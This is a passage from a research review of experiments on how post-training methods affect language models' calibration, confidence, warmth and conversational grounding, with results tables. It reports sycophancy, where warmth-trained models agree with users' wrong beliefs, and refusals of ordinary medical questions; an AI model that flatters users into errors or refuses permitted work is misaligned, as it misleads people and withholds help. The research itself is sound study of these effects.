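It is less clear which kind of confidence rose. Ma and colleagues define token confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. For a solution several hundred tokens long, that product would normally be close to zero, so the average of 0.88 presumably was adjusted for length, covers a shorter stretch of text, or is a confidence score the model generated as text.

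The paper also offers a proof that this kind of training inherently produces overconfidence. It claims that, unless something in the objective rewards variety, any model with the highest possible score must put all its probability on a single correct response. That is too strong, because if a problem has two correct solutions, a model that gives each of them half the time also scores perfectly. The reward allows collapse onto one response but doesn't require it. Nor is a model miscalibrated when it is certain of a correct answer. It becomes miscalibrated when its certainty extends to new problems that it gets wrong. That depends on how training generalises, which has to be tested in experiments like this one.

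Models were also overconfident before RLVR began. On problems from another mathematics competition, every model Ma and colleagues tested had an ECE above 0.3 without any RLVR from them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that stated confidence was poorly calibrated both in the starting model and after RLVR. It concludes that rewarding correct answers alone is not enough to reshape a model's confidence.

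Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with SFT. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples from each of two tasks, answering commonsense questions and judging whether a prompt was safe. For each task, they also tested the models on a second dataset not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

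Yaldiz and colleagues state in their abstract that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models", but the models were already extremely overconfident before training, and RLVR failed to correct this. On CommonsenseQA, the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.168 before training, 0.148 after RLVR and 0.060 after SFT. RLVR lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In the body of the paper, they explain that the drop came largely from better accuracy, while confidence stayed close to 100%.

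Yaldiz and colleagues trace the persistent confidence to the reasoning that comes before the decision. Once a model has written several sentences in favour of option B, the final token just repeats that conclusion, and its probability is near 1 however doubtful the argument was. When they sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, they found no well-calibrated responses for RLVR to reinforce. Token confidence at the end of a chain of reasoning may therefore measure only how clearly the reasoning stated its answer.

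SFT improved calibration for Yaldiz and colleagues but worsened it for Zhu and colleagues, whose training was very different. Zhu and colleagues taught a model to imitate long answers from another AI system. Yaldiz and colleagues taught models to predict a single correct label with no reasoning before it, so the training loss directly penalised misplaced confidence in that label. Their SFT models also skipped the reasoning that pushes the last token's probability towards 1, so we can't attribute their lower ECE to the training signal alone.

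These experiments show that a model can become or stay overconfident without new ratings, but they don't rule out ratings as a cause of the confidence the models started with. Both groups call their starting models "base", but the released Qwen3 models were trained to do more than predict text. Ma and colleagues ran theirs in "non-thinking" mode, which exists only because the developer had already post-trained the model. Some of the initial overconfidence could come from that earlier training, including any ratings it used.

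### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The timing of the measurement also matters, as the earlier figures from Li and colleagues showed for RLVR. Their full comparison covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and three copies trained further on the same mathematics problems. The first copy was trained by SFT on a larger model's solutions, the second by RLVR, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies a target for every token.

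They measured how sharply the model's predictions for the next token were concentrated on a few candidates, and tested whether this score was useful at three points:

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy by majority vote | Accuracy by vote among the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
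| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The RLVR copy tended to start out more confident on the problems it would fail. This is unlikely to be noise, since the AUROC was below 0.5 on all four sets of problems and only 0.255 on the largest, which has 500. An AUROC of 0.320 is still informative, because anyone who knew about the reversal could reverse the ranking and get 0.680, better than any of the other models. The score at this point measures only how confident the model is in its first token, which may depend more on a habitual opening phrase than on the difficulty of the problem.

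Li and colleagues used dips in the models' confidence during reasoning to abandon unpromising solutions early. This worked best for the SFT copy, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9% when they cut the number of tokens to 30% of the full budget. The RLVR copy reached 25.1% at half the budget, then fell to 22.9% at 30%.

The order changed again once the solutions were complete. Only the RLVR copy gained much from restricting the vote to its most confident solutions, while the SFT and distilled copies did worse than with an ordinary majority vote. More than half of the RLVR copy's average gain came from AIME 2025, which has just 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

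Whether RLVR "damages confidence" therefore depends on when the confidence is needed. Software that decides whether a question needs a more powerful model has to judge before any reasoning, while a patient reading the final reply relies on the model's confidence at the end. Li and colleagues' findings are also compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, because their main tests concern ranking, not ECE.

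### Sorting the disagreements

The comparisons that measured confidence on a scale of probability differ in three ways that could explain their conflicting results.

| Comparison | Confidence | Starting model | Training signal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plots | Token | Base | All of post-training | Large relative rise in ECE |
| Zhu and colleagues, SFT | Token | Base | Example answers | ECE usually rises |
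| Zhu and colleagues, PPO | Token | SFT | Rankings by GPT-4 | No significant change |
| Leng and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Stated | SFT | Preferences | Confidence rises slightly, ECE mixed |
| Leng and colleagues, PPO with ratings requested | Stated | SFT | Reward model also scores the rating | Llama close to 100%, Mistral up slightly |
| Sahoo | Token | Released Qwen3 | Agreement with errors | No significant change |
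| Yaldiz and colleagues, RLVR | Token, after reasoning | Released Qwen3 | Correctness | Confidence stays near 100% |
| Ma and colleagues | Unclear | Released Qwen3 | Correctness | Confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98 |

The starting model best explains the differences among these results. Calibration got clearly worse in the two comparisons that started from a true base model. Comparisons that started from a tuned model mostly found small changes, often because confidence was already so high that it could hardly rise. The earlier test of Tulu 3 fits this pattern, since the match between the model's wording and its uncertainty was already weak after SFT and barely changed during DPO and RLVR. A researcher who starts from a released chat model can easily miss damage from earlier training.

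The choice of measure matters mainly because a model could keep its probabilities intact while its words became more certain. The GPT-4 plots concern those probabilities, which users never see. Leng and colleagues measured the Llama model's words but not its probabilities, so their results can't show whether the probabilities were still more informative than the top ratings it gave.

Ratings are not the only training signal that can cause overconfidence. SFT on repetitive answers produced it in LLaMA-7B, and a reward for correct answers increased it in Qwen3-8B. The evidence against ratings is strongest for the confidence that models express in words. In the GPT-3 family, hedges outnumbered strengtheners until the RLHF stage, and the Llama model's stated confidence was nearly total once a reward model scored its claims. For token confidence, the one experiment that separated RLHF from SFT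 found that RLHF added almost no harm, but the training method may have prevented it.

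## Controlled experiments on warmth and attentive conversation

Researchers have run far fewer before-and-after tests of warmth than of calibration. The most direct is *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which tests a model in emotional-support conversations as it goes through SFT and DPO. It counts grounding acts, which measure attentiveness rather than tone.

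### Three grounding acts

The study counts clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant. A follow-up question takes that meaning as understood and asks for more. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding. "O.K." sounds awkward before a clarifying question but natural before a follow-up, so adding it is a simple way to tell the two apart. If the woman with the scan report wrote that her results "came back bad", a chatbot could clarify by asking whether she meant the nodule, or follow up by asking what the radiologist recommended.

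Shaikh and colleagues took 100 written conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and told it to write the next message in the same role. GPT-4 then labelled the main grounding act, if any, in the real message and in the generated one. Its labels matched those of human annotators well overall, but the test set for emotional support contained only five clarifying questions.

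In the emotional-support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for GPT-3.5. They gave acknowledgements in 12.9% of messages, compared with 1.1% for GPT-3.5, and asked clarifying questions in 3.1%, while GPT-3.5 never did. Part of the gap in acknowledgements comes from the definition, which excludes messages that do more than acknowledge. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and went straight on to advice, so the message didn't count despite its sympathetic opening.

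The study also uses Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model used these acts at the same points as the human supporter. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues recruited therapists and counsellors to continue 50 of the conversations independently. Pairs of them reached 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifying questions, though the last figure rests on only four cases. GPT-3.5's agreement with the original supporters was 0.12, 0.03 and 0 respectively. But kappa depends on how often an act is used as well as where, and GPT-3.5 acknowledged so rarely that it could not have scored above about 0.13 on acknowledgements even with perfect placement.

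### Agreement falls during DPO

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed models, so Shaikh and colleagues couldn't tell from their behaviour which stage of training caused the gap. They therefore trained Mistral 7B themselves, with three passes of SFT on example conversations and then three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback, the preference dataset with AI ratings. They saved ten copies of the model during each stage and repeated the emotional-support test on every copy.

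Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during SFT but fell for all three acts during DPO. The correlation between DPO training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

These correlations show that the decline was fairly steady, but not that it was large. Agreement on acknowledgements fell from 0.27 to 0.19, and each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.1. Shaikh and colleagues also started DPO from the SFT copy with the highest agreement. Some of that copy's lead was probably luck, and further training of any kind would tend to erase that part.

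Shaikh and colleagues found more support for this result in a second set of models, released versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback with either DPO or PPO. The table gives the share of messages that contain each act, with kappa in brackets.

| Source of messages | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.29) | 3.1% (0.48) |
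| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama, SFT then PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Agreement fell in all nine comparisons between an SFT model and a version with further preference training. Most of the drops were small, but their consistency is hard to attribute to chance. They occurred with both human and AI ratings, and with both DPO and PPO.

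The number of grounding acts changed less consistently. It fell in the Llama models, which fits Shaikh and colleagues' conclusion that preference optimisation reduces these acts. In Mistral, the total rose from 32.6% to 36.0% of messages because DPO pushed acknowledgements well above the human rate. The DPO model asked fewer follow-up questions and said "I understand" more often, but its timing matched the supporters' less well.

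The preference data suggest one reason for the drop in follow-ups. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred answers contain a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. These figures include every kind of question, even a polite "Would you like to know more?", so they don't isolate grounding acts. But a rater who judges a single reply sees that a question delays the answer, without seeing the better answer it might have led to.

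### A prompt that brings the questions back

Shaikh and colleagues then told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what the person had said, but not to overdo it. Follow-ups rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, about one and a half times the rate for human supporters. Acknowledgements rose from 1.1% to 2.5%, and clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%.

They conclude that the prompt made the model use acknowledgements, clarifying questions and follow-ups too often, without much improving where it placed them. That holds for acknowledgements, where agreement barely changed, and for clarifying questions, where it fell slightly below chance. But it understates the improvement in follow-ups, where agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.26, though this was still below the 0.36 between pairs of counsellors. The model had evidently retained the ability to ask follow-up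 questions, since one paragraph of instructions restored the habit, but the instructions were less successful at teaching it when to ask.

### Newer models and real users

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) moved from simulations to logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users had to clarify in 6% of theirs and correct a misunderstanding in 18%. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns and overused acknowledgements, as the DPO version of Mistral did.

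The study compares these logs with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Those human assistants also asked clarifying questions in only 2% of turns, but their users corrected them in just 3%. So the chatbots asked at least as often as people did, but too rarely for the vague requests and misunderstandings they faced. The comparison is rough because the tasks in the two sets of conversations differ.

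To test other models, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening messages from real users. Some messages, such as "I need to remove a heart", need a clarifying question, some need a follow-up, and some need only an answer. GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored between 25% and 27%, below the 33% expected from random choice. The average score across all the models tested was 96% on messages that needed only an answer and 2% on the rest.

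The scoring is strict, counting "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, though many people would want a list of common causes first. The labels depend on a forecasting model that predicts how a user will continue the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when Shaikh and colleagues used a similar forecaster to decide when to instruct it to ask a question. A forecaster of the same type had helped select the test messages, so the gain may be smaller in other conversations.

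RIFTS shows that models released up to early 2025 still tended to answer without asking questions. It doesn't show whether training on ratings caused this, because it includes no SFT versions of those models for comparison.

More questions might also have a drawback. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that answering a chatbot's clarifying questions can make users feel understood, and suggests that they may then check its answers less carefully, even when errors remain. After answering three sensible questions about her scan, the woman might trust a wrong conclusion more than if the chatbot had given it at once.

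### Tone after DPO, and ratings of empathy

In the closest test of tone, Cheng and colleagues trained a control model with DPO on 500 random preference pairs, and it sounded less human than the original model. However, human-like tone is only an indirect measure of warmth.

The training was also heavy, with ten passes over the 500 pairs. The control's score on one set of easy chat comparisons, in which the chosen answers tend to sound more human, fell from 0.91 to 0.22. Such a large drop suggests that the model may have overfitted to its few training pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the direction in which preference data can push tone than of how far ordinary training would push it.

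Other stages of training can make a model friendlier. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbot answers generally sound more human than ordinary web text, which makes up most pretraining data. They attribute this to later training and to the conversational setting. A chatbot can therefore end up friendlier than its base model even if preference training removes some of the friendliness that earlier stages added.

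This may help explain why people often rate chatbots as empathetic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites another by Lee and colleagues, *Large language models produce responses perceived to be empathic*.

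Such findings count against a strong claim that tuned models have lost the ability to sound warm. They are weaker evidence about the effect of ratings, because comparing a chatbot with a person doesn't show how the chatbot would have sounded without preference training. Third-party evaluators can also judge whether a message reads as compassionate, but not whether it would comfort the person who needed it.

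### Training warmth in directly

In their *Nature* paper, Ibrahim and colleagues tested how training a chatbot on warm examples affects its accuracy. They used supervised fine-tuning, with no raters or reward model, so the study can't show whether training on ratings erodes warmth. It does show that making an already trained model warmer might reduce its accuracy.

The researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, which contained 3,667 replies. The sample was balanced across factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and other requests. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend while keeping its facts. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites by hand.

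Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings in its rewrites, according to their earlier preprint. The training therefore combined a friendly tone with validation. A model trained this way could plausibly start validating users' beliefs as well as their feelings, so the results may not apply to every kind of warmth.

They trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They compared each warm model with its original on general trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (part of the MASK benchmark). To make the medical questions more conversational, they changed openings such as "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to "My brother, a 15-year-old".

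The warm models made more errors on all four tasks. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 points, which is substantial given that the original models had error rates of 4% to 35%.

Some answers show how a friendly style can take the place of answering the question. The preprint includes a warm GPT-4o answer to a question about the deadliest war in which the United States took no part. The model thanked the user for feeling comfortable enough to share, named the Second World War, and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

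Standard knowledge and math benchmarks largely missed the problem. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

### From 7.43 points to "10 to 30"

The abstract of the *Nature* paper reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher in the warm models, which seems to conflict with an average of 7.43. The detailed results in the preprint help reconcile the two figures. Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question in 18 ways, with or without a wrong belief from the user, and with added sentences about the user's mood, relationship to the chatbot or stakes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost after warmth training in four of these conditions.

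| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong belief | Sad user with wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points. Across all 18 conditions, about a third of the results showed losses that large, nearly all from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The largest loss was 27.5 points. The "10 to 30" range therefore fairly describes the worse cases, but 7.43 points is a better estimate of the average effect on a plain question.

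The effect of sadness also varies between models. On average, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the message included a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately". But the increase came from Qwen-32B and the two Llama models. In Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, warmth training reduced accuracy less when users expressed sadness than on plain questions. The researchers wrote only five sad statements, so some of this variation may come from the wording.

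When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. It was already about 7 points higher when the user didn't state one, so most of the gap was not sycophancy in the narrow sense of giving in to the user. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot, which suggests that friendliness from the user doesn't always widen it.

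Refusals may also have inflated some of these figures. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded them on three of the four tasks. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts, while its warm version declined 50. If the warm model got all the extra questions it answered wrong, they would add about three percentage points to its medical error rate. The original model's refusals could be seen as useful caution, but they don't count in its favor here.

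### Warmth or the fine-tuning itself

The cold control is the study's main evidence that warmth caused the errors. The *Nature* version extends it to GPT-4o as well as Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, and these models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. The difference was significant in 79% of conditions.

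The control is weaker for GPT-4o because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for its cold version. Mistral-Small, which had the largest loss on plain questions, had no cold version at all. Cold replies also differ from warm ones in more than warmth, since they were written under instructions to be direct and efficient.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the damage comes mainly from fine-tuning on conversations that look nothing like the test questions. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, in three versions: one with ChatGPT's original replies, one with every reply rewritten to be warm, and one with the tone adapted to the subject. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

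Three of their tests, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, also appear in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Across these tests and the three models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies, 5.9 with the warm ones and 5.8 with the adapted ones. Warm rewriting therefore did not increase the average loss in this experiment.

This seriously challenges the claim that warmth itself lowers accuracy, but it doesn't overturn the evidence from the cold control. If fine-tuning on these conversations always lowered accuracy, the cold versions of Qwen-32B and Llama-70B should have become less accurate too. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models. Their unmodified replies came from ChatGPT, so the models may have learned its mistakes along with its style. They also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, while Ibrahim and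 colleagues asked for free-text answers, which leave more room for friendly but evasive replies. Training larger models on the unmodified replies, with Ibrahim and colleagues' settings, would be a more decisive test.

The same experiment shows that empathy can fall without training on new ratings. Training on ChatGPT's original replies lowered the three models' empathy scores on mental-health questions by 0.22, 0.91 and 0.36 on a five-point scale, as scored by an AI judge. The training used no preference comparisons, although OpenAI had already tuned the chatbot that wrote the replies.

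Shi and colleagues also question how researchers measure warmth. They had people rate the empathy of different answers to the same question, then checked whether automatic scores picked the same answer as more empathetic. SocioT, the warmth score used by both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues, matched people's choice 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o and about 50% for guessing. Empathy differs from warmth, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed with human raters that their trained models seemed warmer. The result casts more doubt on the earlier audits of preference data, whose finding that people choose less warm answers depends on SocioT.

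### Gaining warmth at a lower cost

One way to reduce the downsides of warmth training is to train for warmth only where it is useful. Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples from the training portions of existing benchmarks and related sources. The replies were direct for math questions, professional for medical questions, firm in correcting mistaken users, and warm for people seeking emotional support. For comparison, they also made a version in which every reply was warm.

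General accuracy was mostly preserved in both versions. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the uniformly warm models lost at most 3 points on any test. This supports the argument about mismatched data, though the models' training data also included questions similar to those in the tests.

Honesty under pressure did depend on tone. The table gives scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and on CounselBench, the set of mental-health questions.

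| Model | MASK honesty: before, all warm, adapted tone | CounselBench, out of 5: before, all warm, adapted tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50, 0.27, 0.42 | 3.47, 3.61, 3.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31, 0.22, 0.51 | 3.95, 3.56, 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68, 0.55, 0.62 | 3.55, 3.64, 3.58 |

All three models became less honest when every training reply was warm, and all three did better with an adapted tone. Both versions used the same user prompts, so this is good evidence that indiscriminate warmth can damage honesty, even though the paper's title suggests otherwise. MASK has only 125 items, but the two versions differ by 7 to 29 points.

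Neither version raised any model's empathy score on CounselBench by more than 0.14 points, and both lowered Qwen3-8B's. The uniformly warm version of the larger ShareGPT dataset had raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Shi and colleagues therefore preserved accuracy partly by giving up most of the extra warmth, at least by this measure. On their own empathy scores, the uniformly warm models came first in 17 of 18 comparisons with the original and adapted-tone models.

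A prompt can sometimes add warmth without retraining. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm raised Llama-70B's accuracy in 15 of 18 conditions. In the three exceptions, the user combined a wrong belief with anger, sadness or high stakes. The same instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

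Shi and colleagues got similarly mixed results from an instruction to be warm in every reply. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved accuracy on medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when instructed to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts. But even under the best prompt, it agreed with the user's stated view in 89% of the sycophancy tests.

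Messages like the frightened woman's need both kinds of response at once. Shi and colleagues tested how models handle such messages by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. With these additions, the original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering. After training on the smaller dataset, accuracy fell by only 4 points with either tone. The emotional sentences also made the models more honest on MASK. This seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding about sad users, though Shi and colleagues used different questions and models.

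*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to separate warmth from compliance with unsafe requests. Its method improved safety and raised warmth above the original level in every model, but modestly reduced general knowledge. The paper proposes that warmth and compliance correspond to overlapping directions in a model's activations, so training for one also increases the other. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because ordinary warmth training also reduced the overlap in all four models, and the new method reduced it further in only three.

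None of these methods trains warmth through ratings. Shi and colleagues came closest in a preliminary experiment, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, plus terms for length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse and it became slightly more sycophantic. The experiment was a single training run, and the reward did not check whether the answers were correct.

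## Experiments in restoring calibration

Attempts to repair a tuned model's calibration also test how training damaged it. If a repair restores calibration without adding information about the questions, the model must have retained information about which answers were uncertain. A repair that reuses weights from before tuning or trains on correct answers is weaker evidence of this, because it may have supplied that information itself.

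### One temperature for every question

The simplest fix is to rescale the model's probabilities without changing its weights. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this on an Anthropic chat model trained with RLHF. The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. That temperature reduces a 97% probability for one of two options to 80%, without changing which option is more likely.

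A low ECE alone wouldn't prove that the model had kept the information, since giving every answer the same confidence can score just as well. But a temperature that merely flattened the probabilities would tend to fail on a test with a different average accuracy, and the same temperature worked on three tests. We would expect this if training had sharpened the probabilities roughly evenly. In the idealised two-answer case, a restoring temperature of 2.5 corresponds to a drift penalty of about 0.67, so the sharpening was much milder than the formula predicts for the usual penalties of 0.01 to 0.1.

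Kadavath and colleagues called this "a quick experiment" and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could undo. Later results from four open models partly support the warning. Xiao and colleagues, who had blamed overconfidence on preference collapse, fitted a temperature to each model as a baseline for their own method. This cut ECE by 42% to 60% on questions like those used for fitting. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used for fitting, it cut ECE by 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo 2, so one temperature evidently doesn't suit every kind of question in every model.

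### Asking for a number

A user can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with five RLHF chat models, using questions on trivia (TriviaQA), science exams (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They wanted to compare the models' stated confidence with their token probabilities, but most of the companies didn't reveal these, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one.

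They asked for the stated confidence in several ways. In the simplest prompt, they asked for one guess with a probability, and in another they asked for four guesses with a probability for each. The four-guess prompt is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The table gives the ECE from sampling, from one guess and from four guesses, in that order.

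| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

The paper's main result is that asking models to state their confidence often halves their expected calibration error (ECE). On the science questions, this improvement depended on asking for alternative answers. Asking for a single guess barely helped GPT-4 and worsened Claude 2's calibration. The wording of the request also matters a lot. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its probability in a second turn, its ECE on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

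Better ECE also didn't always mean more informative confidence. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence was less inflated than its confidence estimated by sampling, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably, scoring lower on this measure for both TriviaQA (0.793 against 0.865) and SciQ (0.648 against 0.707).

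The result closest to ordinary hedging came from a prompt that asked for phrases instead of numbers, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted each phrase into a probability using a survey of 123 people. ChatGPT's phrases were at least as well calibrated as its single numerical guesses on all three datasets, and GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases for the questions about misconceptions than for the others. So these RLHF models could express degrees of doubt in words when a prompt supplied the phrases. But Tian and colleagues didn't ask base or SFT versions for their confidence, so the result doesn't show how much of this ability was lost in training.

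These are old models, and later checks have been less encouraging. Stated and token confidence were only weakly related in the 30 models that Zhang and colleagues compared. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a case where stated confidence missed information that token probabilities still contained. After a Qwen model went through RLVR on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probability of its answer scored 0.72. Both were badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.36. In a copy trained on mathematics, neither was much use for spotting errors.

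### Averaging the weights before and after alignment

If a developer still has the base model, it can mix the base weights with the tuned ones. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this for Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The simplest version takes a weighted average of every parameter:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

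Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the finished chat model. The method involves no training. Hu and colleagues mostly used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the two versions gave nearly identical results. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B along the path. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and length. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

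| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 32.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

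The model halfway between the base and tuned models is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.265, which is half the tuned model's but still eleven times the base model's. Hu and colleagues call such points "sweet spots". The ECE is close to the average of the other two models' scores, as one might expect, but the higher accuracy is surprising, and they have no formal theory of why a mixture should beat both models.

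The merge that does best on a knowledge test can still be a poor chatbot. At the halfway point, Gemma follows instructions far less reliably and loses nearly all of the safety gain on ToxiGen. Even at $\lambda = 0.9$, about two thirds of that gain is gone. Hu and colleagues write that no merged model is less safe than the public base model, but their figures don't quite support this. The Qwen base model scores 60.3 on ToxiGen, and its merges score slightly worse, between 57.8 and 59.3.

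The loss in instruction following varies between models. For Gemma-3-27B at $\lambda = 0.9$, ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.478 to 0.341 and accuracy rose by two points, while IFEval fell by only three points. For Llama-3.1-8B at the same setting, ECE fell by two thirds with no change in accuracy, but IFEval dropped from 73% to 39%. Anyone using this method would have to test the full range of $\lambda$ on their own model.

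Hu and colleagues argue that averaging is better than temperature correction because it needs no labelled questions and can raise accuracy, which temperature correction cannot. Those are fair points, but they don't support the claim with a measured comparison of the two methods.

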